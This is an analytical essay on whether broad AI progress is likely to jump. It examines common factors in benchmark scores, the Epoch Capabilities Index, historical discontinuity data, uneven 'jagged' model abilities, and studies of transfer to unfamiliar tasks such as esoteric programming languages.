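Many people, including AI Impacts, expect broad measures of progress to jump less often than narrow ones, which is one reason to doubt that this breadth makes sudden progress more likely. AI Impacts gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. Miles traveled per dollar on a Xootr should jump more often than miles per dollar on scooters in general, which should jump more often than miles per dollar for all transport.

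A simple case shows why. Suppose that an index of AI progress is the average of 20 trends with equal weights, each measured in years of progress. One trend jumps 50 years ahead and the other 19 continue as before. The index moves ahead by

$$\frac{50\ \text{years}}{20} = 2.5\ \text{years}$$

On AI Impacts' scale, a 50-year jump in one trend counts as a moderate discontinuity, but the 2.5-year jump it would cause in an average of 20 trends doesn't count. The index would also move in small steps more often than any one trend jumps, since a jump in any of the 20 would move it. Very large jumps would still show up in the index, since a twentieth of the seven-thousand-year jump from nuclear weapons is 350 years.

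This calculation assumed that the other trends stayed where they were. If the trends tend to surprise people together, the average is less smooth. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of each trend's yearly surprise, meaning how far its progress in a year typically departs from what people expected. Let $r$ be the correlation between the surprises in any two trends. The variance of an average of $n$ trends has $n$ terms for the trends themselves and $n(n-1)$ terms for the pairs:

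$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n s^2 + n(n-1) r s^2\right] = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

As $n$ grows, the second term in the last bracket vanishes, leaving the first. The table gives the standard deviation of the average when $s = 1$.

| Correlation between surprises | 1 trend | 20 trends | 100 trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
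| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An average of 100 uncorrelated trends is ten times as steady as a single trend. If the trends have a correlation of 0.8, the average is barely steadier than a single trend, and adding another thousand would hardly help.

If one underlying ability drives performance on many tasks, a broad index of AI could be nearly as jumpy as its parts, because averaging does little to smooth out jumps that the tasks share. But the underlying ability could itself improve gradually, so someone who expects a sudden broad advance still has to explain what would make that ability jump.

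### Evidence for a common factor

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for over a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain the pattern. A *common factor* is a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), such a factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation among people.

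Researchers began applying the same methods to language models around 2023, with mixed results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts that Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models and found three factors: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They thought it looked more like accumulated knowledge than intelligence in the full sense, and they saw little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) argued that a few dimensions could summarize the test scores of about 100 public models.

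Later work with newer models mostly supports a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 widely used tests and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. It concludes that many supposedly different tests measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* makes the related criticism of the whole literature that a factor study can reveal the structure of intelligence only if its tests cover most of the relevant abilities, and psychologists needed decades to assemble such tests for people.

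Epoch AI compared how different tests rank the same models. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. A model that is good at math is therefore usually good at coding too. The single weighted sum of test scores that best captures the differences between models accounted for about half of the variation. A second dimension was only borderline significant. Its top scorers were all Claude models, which were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and math, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

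The formula behind the table above needs the correlation between surprises in different trends over time, so 0.68 and 0.73 (the median over all pairs of tests) are the wrong figures to look up there. The studies give the correlation between scores across models, which range from old and weak to new and strong. A 2019 model will lose to a 2025 model on almost any test. Two abilities that both improved steadily for six years will therefore look closely related in such data, even if an unexpected advance in one never came with an advance in the other. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates will tend to show higher correlations. Krakauer adds that developers train on overlapping text from the internet and optimize for well-known tests, which could also raise the correlations without any shared ability.

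Krakauer's own results vary with the period. For 19 models on five tests, the first factor accounted for 90% of the variation. He also compared periods using a set of four tests. The factor's share was 92% between March 2023 and March 2024, when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger. It fell to 64% after September 2024, when developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The average correlation between tests dropped from 0.90 to 0.43. Krakauer acknowledges that the decline is only suggestive, because the later period contains just four models.

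### Deep or contingent

Even a reliable common factor could have two quite different explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent", and both would produce much the same scores. In a deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all.

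In the deep world, one discovery might make AI suddenly better at everything. In the contingent world, each gain takes effort, so a sudden advance across the board would require a sudden increase in effort across the board.

Epoch AI took Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced math. Developers also spend heavily on specialized training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if every improvement spread by itself. By May 2026 the evidence was less clear. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models were still better at software than their general level implied, but that the two latest models in the comparison were within a point of their general level in math. This narrowing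 doesn't settle much, since Anthropic may have started to work harder on math.

### What the broad index has done

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one score, is the nearest thing to a long-running broad measure of AI. Its zero point and units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A highly specialized system may score low even if it is excellent in its own field.

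Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. The index therefore shows a broad speed-up, which one new training approach seems to have caused. If Krakauer's figures hold up, the common factor was weakening at the same time, because the new approach helped more with hard reasoning than with recalling facts.

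The scores also give a rough estimate of the size of the jump at the start of the new trend. OpenAI's o1-mini, in September 2024, scored 136.6, which was 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 12 weeks earlier. At 6 points a year, o1-mini was about 0.9 years early. At the slower pace between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 3 points a year, it was about 2 years early. Either way, the jump was far too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

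GPT-4 might be a better candidate for a jump. Epoch AI found that it stayed at the top of the index for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. But the published scores start in February 2023, only a month before GPT-4's release, so they include no earlier trend to compare it with.

Scores on single tests have risen much more abruptly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026. A few months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On the broad index, Fable 5 was less than one point above the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Part of this contrast comes from comparing Fable 5 with an earlier Anthropic model on the math test but with the previous leader on the index. GPT-5.5 had already reached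 about 75% on the same math problems, so the best score by any company rose by 13 points rather than 78. Percentages also exaggerate gains in the middle of a test's range. On Epoch AI's charts, scores on a test follow an S-shaped curve as general capability rises, and when the curve is steep, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most problems to solving most of them.

The index's scale has a similar problem. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the intervals on such an index depend on modeling assumptions, just as going from an IQ of 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Equal gains in points count as equally impressive on the index, but a model with different assumptions could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. A straight line on the index is therefore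 fairly weak evidence that general capability, however defined, has grown evenly.

### When a broad record jumps and its parts don't

Like an average, a record can be a broad measure. The greatest height any man-made object has reached is one example, because it counts balloons, guns and rockets. But a record uses the best result rather than the average, so it does not smooth out surprises.

Grace uses altitude to show how a smooth narrow trend can disturb a broader one. Rockets started far below the altitude record but improved faster than everything else. Once they passed it, the record suddenly began to climb at the rockets' pace. In AI Impacts' data, the V-2 rocket reached 85 kilometers in 1942, twice the height of the Paris Gun's shells and 120 years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts did not count it among the robust discontinuities.

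When a newcomer overtakes the old record holder, the record starts rising faster, but overtaking alone doesn't make it jump. Suppose the old record stands at 10 and gains 1 a year, while a newcomer stands at 2 and gains 3 a year. They meet at 14 after four years, and from then on the record gains 3 a year. The record jumps only if something keeps the newcomer out for a while. If the newcomer can't compete until it reaches 20, it enters after six years, when the old record is at 16, and the record jumps by 4, or four years of progress at the old rate.

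Aeroplanes crossing the Atlantic were this kind of newcomer, and in AI Impacts' data the narrower trend was smoother than the broader one. The speed record for aeroplanes had only one discontinuity of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, a jump of 19 years. The speed record for getting a military payload across the Atlantic by any means had a discontinuity of 351 years with the first non-stop flight.

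A general AI system could enter hundreds of fields where the best performer is now a person or a specialized program. Even a model that improves steadily may be useless in a field until it is reliable enough to work without constant checking. The model could enter many fields within a year or two if their reliability thresholds are similar, but it will enter them one by one over decades if the thresholds are far apart. Breadth makes rapid entry possible, but its likelihood depends on how evenly the model's abilities match what the fields require.

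### What the AI Impacts figures can tell

One kind of breadth smooths progress and another disturbs it, so it would be useful to count how often each effect has prevailed in the past. AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends in a way that comes close to allowing this. A *feature* is a desirable quality that isn't the main point of the work, such as the size of a ship. A *performance proxy* roughly captures the point of the work, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day. A *value proxy* also takes costs into account. The group also separated trends about products from technical ones, such as the energy of particle accelerators, and from trends about whole industries or societies.

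| Type of trend | Number of trends | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 81% |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| All other types | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

These figures include discontinuities that were not robust. The 22 trends that are not product features averaged 0.7 discontinuities each, so the gap is about as wide as it was for large discontinuities alone. If product features are narrow and the rest are broad, this strongly supports the idea that narrow measures jump more often.

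These categories don't really separate narrow measures from broad ones, though. A feature differs from a performance proxy in how close it is to the purpose of the work, and a measure can be central to that purpose and still very narrow, like the amount of cotton cleaned in a day. None of the 38 trends measures how many different things a single machine can do. The technical features are as narrow as anything in the collection, yet they averaged only one discontinuity per trend, and half of them had none. Grace had thought that trends might get smoother as they depend on more parts, so that the energy in a fuel would change more abruptly than the speed of a car. She noted that finding so few discontinuities in these basic physical measures was somewhat at odds with this.

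Two subjects also account for at least 37 of the 73 discontinuities in product features. The two trends in the size of British warships had 17 between them, and the four overlapping trends in the height of buildings and other structures had at least five each. Counting trends with at least one discontinuity instead reduces this effect, and the gap shrinks to 81% against 32%. Grace gives two further reasons for caution. People may be better at spotting possible jumps in product features, which would have brought the features most prone to jumps into the study. The collection also has only three value proxies. None had a discontinuity, but they were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers could have missed some.

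A fairer test would compare nested measures of the same thing, as in the scooter example, or track the range of tasks that one kind of machine can do. The two aeroplane trends are nested measures, and their comparison went against the usual expectation, but one pair isn't enough to establish a rule.

### The AlphaZero argument

Some people think AlphaZero was a discontinuity in the ability of one system to play many games. This 2017 DeepMind program reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Earlier champions such as Deep Blue could play only one game. On this view, similar technologies should be more likely to produce other discontinuities.

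AI Impacts has not investigated whether the jump was real. It replies that a jump on a measure nobody had tried to improve means little, and that a single discontinuity among AI's many lines of progress would not raise expectations by much. It would take the argument more seriously if the jump proved substantial and earlier researchers had been working toward the same goal.

The "same system" could mean the learning method or a trained network. DeepMind used one learning method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so the network that played chess could not play Go. If breadth means what one system can already do, each trained network was as narrow as Deep Blue. The learning method was broader, and would score higher for that on Legg and Hutter's formula if the untrained program is treated as the agent.

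Counting games doesn't give much of a trend either. If the best earlier programs each mastered one game and AlphaZero's method mastered three, the series is flat and then triples. After a flat trend, almost any increase looks like centuries of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts excludes the related case of a measure rising above zero for the first time, because that happens once with every new kind of thing. Showing that breadth had jumped would require a longer record of how many games a single method could learn, including the mediocre results before AlphaZero, and some evidence that people cared about the number.

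## Uneven ability across tasks

Counting the tasks a system can do, such as the three games that AlphaZero's method mastered, doesn't show how much its skill varies from one task to the next. In current AI, it varies a lot. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, said in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that the best models of a year earlier could answer about half of a set of PhD-level questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

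A system has an *uneven profile* if it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find about equally hard. Many researchers call this jaggedness. The standard is human ability, but no person is equally good at everything. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the same pattern as those of people in general. A model that chatted fluently but needed several minutes to multiply two four-digit numbers would be fairly smooth, because most people are like that too.

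### The consultants' experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier" became common after a 2023 field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants realistic tasks and access to GPT-4. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts that the 758 consultants did much better with the model on tasks it could handle, and worse on a task of similar difficulty that it couldn't. On the tasks it could handle, they worked 25% faster and their results were 40% better, according to the blog post *we are all spiky* (2025). On the other task, they became far more likely to give a wrong answer, probably because they trusted the model too much.

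GPT-4 is long obsolete, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns against treating an old model's failures as evidence about the next one. But the consultants' difficulty may outlast the failures. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it will go wrong.

### What an average hides

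Suppose two systems take tests of ten abilities, each scored out of 100. The flat system scores 70 on all ten. The uneven system scores 87 on eight and 2 on the other two. Both average 70.

Other ways of combining the scores do separate them. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. For the uneven system, this gives

$$\left(87^{8} \times 2^{2}\right)^{1/10} \approx 41$$

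| | Flat system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 70 | 41 |
| Minimum | 70 | 2 |

The right choice depends on how the abilities combine. The arithmetic mean makes sense if each task needs only one ability, because a weakness then affects only the tasks that need that ability. The geometric mean suits a job with ten steps that each need a different ability, where a mistake at any step ruins the result. If the scores are percentage chances of getting a step right, and the steps are independent, the flat system finishes the job 2.8% of the time ($0.7^{10}$) and the uneven one about 0.013% ($0.87^8 \times 0.02^2$). The minimum is appropriate if the weakest ability limits everything else.

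### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of profile to real models. It defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. The ten abilities it scores come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from over a century of test results. The paper deliberately leaves out the theory's physical abilities, such as movement and touch. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

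| Ability (points out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

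A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, in which GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories. Sample questions for this ability test whether a system can recall an address from earlier in the day, summarize the ending of a novel draft it read the day before, or apply a formatting standard that the user explained that week.

Developers can work around the gap by putting everything relevant into the text the model reads before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They consider this one expensive and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Another workaround is a harness that keeps notes for the model. An employer may not care which part of the system stores the information, as long as the system works, so a profile of the model alone can understate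 the memory of the whole system.

The paper warns that a system could total 90% with no long-term memory. Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a stricter score, which averages the results from a range of means, including the arithmetic and the geometric. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure, down from its total of 58% in an earlier version of the first paper.

Fourati also imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage score is 30% instead of 0. On the profile in the table, this change would raise the arithmetic mean from 57 to 60, the minimum from 0 to 30, and the geometric mean from 0 to 54. The same improvement can therefore look small or very large, depending on which mean is used. The geometric mean rises so much partly because the memory score starts at exactly zero. If it started at 1%, the geometric mean would rise only from 39 to 54.

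More recent scores are hard to find. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from March 2026, has its own list of ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Under its protocol, testers give an AI system and a representative sample of people the same range of cognitive tasks, then place the system within the distribution of human scores. This would show how unusual a weakness is among people, which a points total can't do. Google launched a public competition to create the missing tests.

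### Whether the gaps are shrinking

Morris and colleagues suggest a way to track unevenness over time. For each task, they take the number of standard deviations by which a model is above or below the human average, and call it $z_i$. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these numbers over all $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i - \bar{z}\right)^2}$$

An index of 0 means that the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task. In a worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a math contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 above the average on the math contest and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, so the index fell to 0.91. The example uses only two tests and is meant to illustrate the method.

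A larger comparison also found uneven ability across tasks. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six Gemini models nine tests, most of them modeled on a standard adult IQ test. The oldest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored from 29% to 96% depending on the test, and the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored from 80% to 100%.

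Galatzer-Levy and colleagues still emphasize the unevenness, and suggest that it may reflect a basic limit in how developers build these models. One of their main pieces of evidence is a set of algebra puzzles, which they presented as both text and pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of the text versions and 28% of the picture versions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of both, which is evidence against a basic limit, at least for these puzzles. Scores for spotting what is missing from a picture rose more slowly, from 53% to 80%.

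The narrowing is partly an effect of the scale. A model that scores 100% on a test can't score any higher, so its weaker scores catch up even if its underlying strengths are still growing. The jaggedness index has a similar problem, because Morris and colleagues cap each result in their example at three standard deviations from the human average. A model that was ten standard deviations above people at one task and four above at another would count as perfectly smooth.

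GPT-5's scores varied more than GPT-4's across the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed. With each ability rescaled to 100 points, the standard deviation was 27 points for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-5. GPT-4's scores had less room to differ because it was weak at so many of the abilities.

The choice of tests can also keep unevenness visible, because once models do well on one test, researchers look for something models still find hard. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, replaced a test that models had almost mastered. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by ddxgz, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on it, against a human baseline of 100%. The weakness was real, since people could do the task, but researchers found it because they were looking for one. Models also have gaps in ordinary skills. TinyFish (2026), reporting on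 Stanford University's annual AI Index, notes that one leading model read analog clocks correctly about 50% of the time, while people manage around 90%. Meanwhile, the best score on a test of operating a computer rose from 12% to 66% in about a year.

Gaps in ability on a fixed set of tests tend to shrink, while new tests reveal other gaps. Nobody has a complete list of tasks, so counting weaknesses cannot show whether the total number is falling.

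### Why the unevenness may last

Toner expects AI to keep improving but to stay very uneven. One reason is that some work is much easier to check. Developers can train a model by rewarding it for correct results, which works well for math and code, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the recent speed-up in AI progress may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

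Tasks also differ in how easily a user can give a model the relevant background. A programmer can paste in a whole code base, but a colleague of Toner's who manages university finances has to use several clumsy websites, work out which guidance is out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception. A model that serves a research team well may be unsafe for a military, whose enemies will try to trick it. Much work is also physical. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds and rebuilds parts for his experiments.

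These are good reasons to expect some abilities to arrive much later than others, but none sets a permanent limit. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and may be very disruptive long before that. Amodei's claim that developers fix most known weaknesses within months is compatible with her view if new weaknesses keep turning up, or if the ones that take longer to fix are those that developers can't easily create training data for.

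Another reply is that people are uneven too, and the economy copes by employing specialists. But employers know roughly what to expect from a specialist. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. The common factor in AI test scores doesn't contradict this, because it describes how models rank against one another. If every model were excellent at math and terrible at reading clocks, and the better models were slightly better at both, the two scores could correlate perfectly while each model's abilities remained extremely uneven.

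Unevenness might also stop mattering. *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay by Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, describes the writer Tomas Pueyo's view that human ability stays roughly fixed while AI ability grows quickly. On this view, AI might always be worse at running a vending machine than at math, but this will hardly matter once it runs vending machines better than any person. Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replies that some gaps, such as the lack of lasting memory, may be much harder to close than researchers expect.

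### The last weak skill

If Pueyo is right, the weakest abilities will reach human level last, when the others are far beyond it. AI Impacts considers an argument for sudden change based on this, which it calls "uneven skills". To replace a person at a job, a machine must be at least adequate at everything the job requires. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive everywhere, for example, they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety might jump when such cars become common. Similarly, the first AI that is adequate at everything would be far above human level at most things.

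Suppose the uneven system from the earlier example gains ten points a year in every ability, on a scale with no upper limit. If working alone requires a score of 70 in every ability, the system can do so after 6.8 years, when its two weak abilities reach 70 and the other eight are at 155. On those eight abilities, an employer who could use only machines that work alone would go directly from a person's 70 to a machine's 155.

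AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common and large discontinuities are rare, so the effect can't often be large. It also doubts that machines usually have to replace people all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation. In the numerical example, the employer could have used the eight strong abilities from the start and had a person cover the other two. Those eight would then have risen smoothly from 87 to 155.

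The consultants' experiment supports this reply. GPT-4 made consultants' work better and faster years before any system could do their whole job. One Useful Thing gives a more extreme case, in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 reviews of medical evidence in two days, which would normally have taken about 12 work-years. The model couldn't email study authors to ask for unpublished data, so the work couldn't be fully automated, but the researchers still got most of the benefit. Such teamwork has limits, however, and the consultants did worse when they relied on GPT-4 for a task it wasn't suited to.

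AI Impacts grants that people can't always make use of an AI's strengths. If a computer reacts very quickly but can't steer safely, a human driver can't use its speed. The same may be true of much office work. A model that can do a day's work in minutes loses most of that advantage if it has to wait for a person at every step, so removing the last human step could suddenly speed up the whole process. Employers have an incentive to reduce these waits before then. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that as long as AI's worst performance is below human level, reorganizing jobs so they are easier to divide may bring large gains. The uneven skills argument is therefore most plausible for fast work that is hard to split up.

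Mollick expects "lurches" when developers fix a weakness that was holding back everything else. His example is Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator that could draw whole presentation slides with readable text. But AI systems were already making slides by writing code, and Mollick says those slides had improved a lot, though they were a little dull. The new method replaced one that was only somewhat worse, much as AI Impacts would expect.

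Unevenness could make change more gradual. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that very uneven systems will tend to complement workers, who can cover for the systems' weaknesses. A system with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until it became better value than people, and then replace them quickly and on a large scale. Employers can hand over work in stages if ten abilities reach human level in ten different years, but may hand it over all at once if they all do so in the same year. On this hypothesis, narrowing the gaps between a model's abilities would make sudden replacement more likely.

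## Transfer: using what was learned in domains that are new

A model with an uneven profile could still do well at unfamiliar work if its strengths carried over to domains it did not train on, which is called transfer. Psychologists distinguish *near transfer*, to a domain much like the old one, from *far transfer*, to a domain that has little in common with the old one. A car driver who can drive a van on the first try shows near transfer. If years of chess made someone better at running a hospital, that would be far transfer.

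Researchers have measured the difference with programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with Pyth, a language derived from Python. A few solved examples raised models' accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, because the models could reuse what they knew of Python. When Sharma and Chopra gave models solved examples in five languages that work on entirely different principles, accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

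### Knowing that a task is new

To demonstrate transfer, a researcher has to show that the model wasn't already trained on the task. This is hard when the model was trained on most public text and its developer keeps the training data secret. Familiar tests can also overstate a model's ability. Sharma and Chopra recount that when researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems, some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8%.

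Researchers have four main ways of making a task new, and each has a weakness.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change a rule of a familiar task | Addition in base 9 | The new version may be harder as well as less familiar |
| Use an obscure or invented language | A program written as a play | Obscure material may still be in the training data |
| Write tasks after the training data ends | This month's contest problems | New problems often resemble old ones |
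| Use problems nobody has solved | A mathematical conjecture | The answer is new, but the field may be very familiar |

Researchers can at least estimate how rare material is in obscure programming languages. In May 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 labelled as Brainfuck (a language with only eight commands) and 11 labelled as Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. Developers also have no commercial reason to train models on the obscure languages.

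### Negative results from 2023 to 2025

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues took 11 familiar tasks and changed a rule in each. For example, 35 + 47 is 82 in ordinary base 10, but 83 in base 9, which has no digit 9. Models such as GPT-4 did much worse on the altered versions, even when a separate check showed they understood the new rule. They mostly stayed above chance, which suggests they had some of the general skill. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes the result as evidence that models often rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer easily. But people also add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9, so worse performance alone doesn't prove that a model was reciting.

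In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, though the best models' scores barely changed. The researchers then added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In a problem about picking kiwis, for example, they added that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Scores fell by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, dropped 17.5%.

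Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so ten discs take at least 1,023. Models solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when they were given the algorithm. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although their token limit allowed more.

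Alex Lawsen, an AI researcher, replied within days that the experiment had counted models as failing some puzzles that were impossible to solve. In one, pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions, which six or more pairs can't do in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also pointed out that the answers to large Tower of Hanoi puzzles were too long for the models' output limits. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models succeeded with 15 discs, which take 32,767 moves.

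These replies explain many of the failures, but not one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five discs, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed to get three pairs across the river, which takes only 11. The Apple researchers suggested that the web contains few examples of river crossings of that size. If so, the model's skill depended on how familiar the puzzle was, as one would expect if transfer is weak.

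### Little-used programming languages in 2026

EsoLang-Bench applied this kind of test to newer models. The models had to solve 80 short programming problems, such as sorting numbers or checking whether brackets match, in each of five obscure languages, with full documentation of the language. The best of them solved all 80 in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any obscure language, even with several rounds of feedback.

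In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, whose programs run across a two-dimensional grid, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that ran but often did the wrong thing. In the three other languages with the least public code, most of its programs broke the language's rules and didn't run. The languages are also awkward by design. A human Python programmer would struggle with Brainfuck too, so a low score is due partly to difficulty and partly to unfamiliarity.

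A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same problems in a harness where they could edit files and run programs as often as they liked. It covered four of the five languages, because the interpreter for the other was too slow. GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems, including every one in Shakespeare.

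The strongest models did this largely by avoiding the unfamiliar language. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code for it, and the result, 13 times as long, passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned this trick, scores fell sharply. Combining the two studies shows how much GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck depended on what it could use:

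| What GPT-5.4 had to work with | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2.5% |
| Up to five attempts, with feedback | 6.2% |
| Unlimited test runs, writing Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| Unlimited test runs, with generator programs allowed | 98.8% |

The setups differ in other ways. For example, a model in the harness could reuse helper programs it had written for earlier problems. But most of the improvement clearly came from tools and a good strategy.

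By the definition used here, this is transfer, since the model used its knowledge of Python to succeed in a language it had hardly seen. It didn't have to become fluent in Brainfuck, and an employer with an unusual in-house language might not care whether it did. But the method requires a way to get from the familiar domain to the new one. GPT-5.4 could translate Python into Brainfuck because both languages can express any computation and the model could run every attempt to check it. Nothing comparable connects Python to a task like negotiating with a supplier.

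Models that scored similarly on familiar programming work differed widely in unfamiliar languages. The six models scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, mostly in Python, but between 11% and 99.7% in the obscure languages. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 77% on SWE-Bench Verified and 11% in the obscure languages, while Opus 4.6 scored 80% and 87%.

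Telling weaker models about the winning strategy barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with or without written advice. With a library of Python helper code, it solved 64, as many as Opus. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7, even with the library. So the ability to transfer varies between models, and a model's breadth on common tasks predicts it poorly.

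### Training in one subject, gains in another

Another way to study transfer is to train a model in one subject and test it in others. Developers now improve reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and so works best in math and code, where answers are easy to check. If the gains spread to subjects where answers are hard to check, developers would not need to train models on each one separately.

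*When Domains Interact* (2026) trained copies of a small model on math, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four improved the model's math. Science improved somewhat with training on other subjects, but logic and puzzles hardly improved without direct training.

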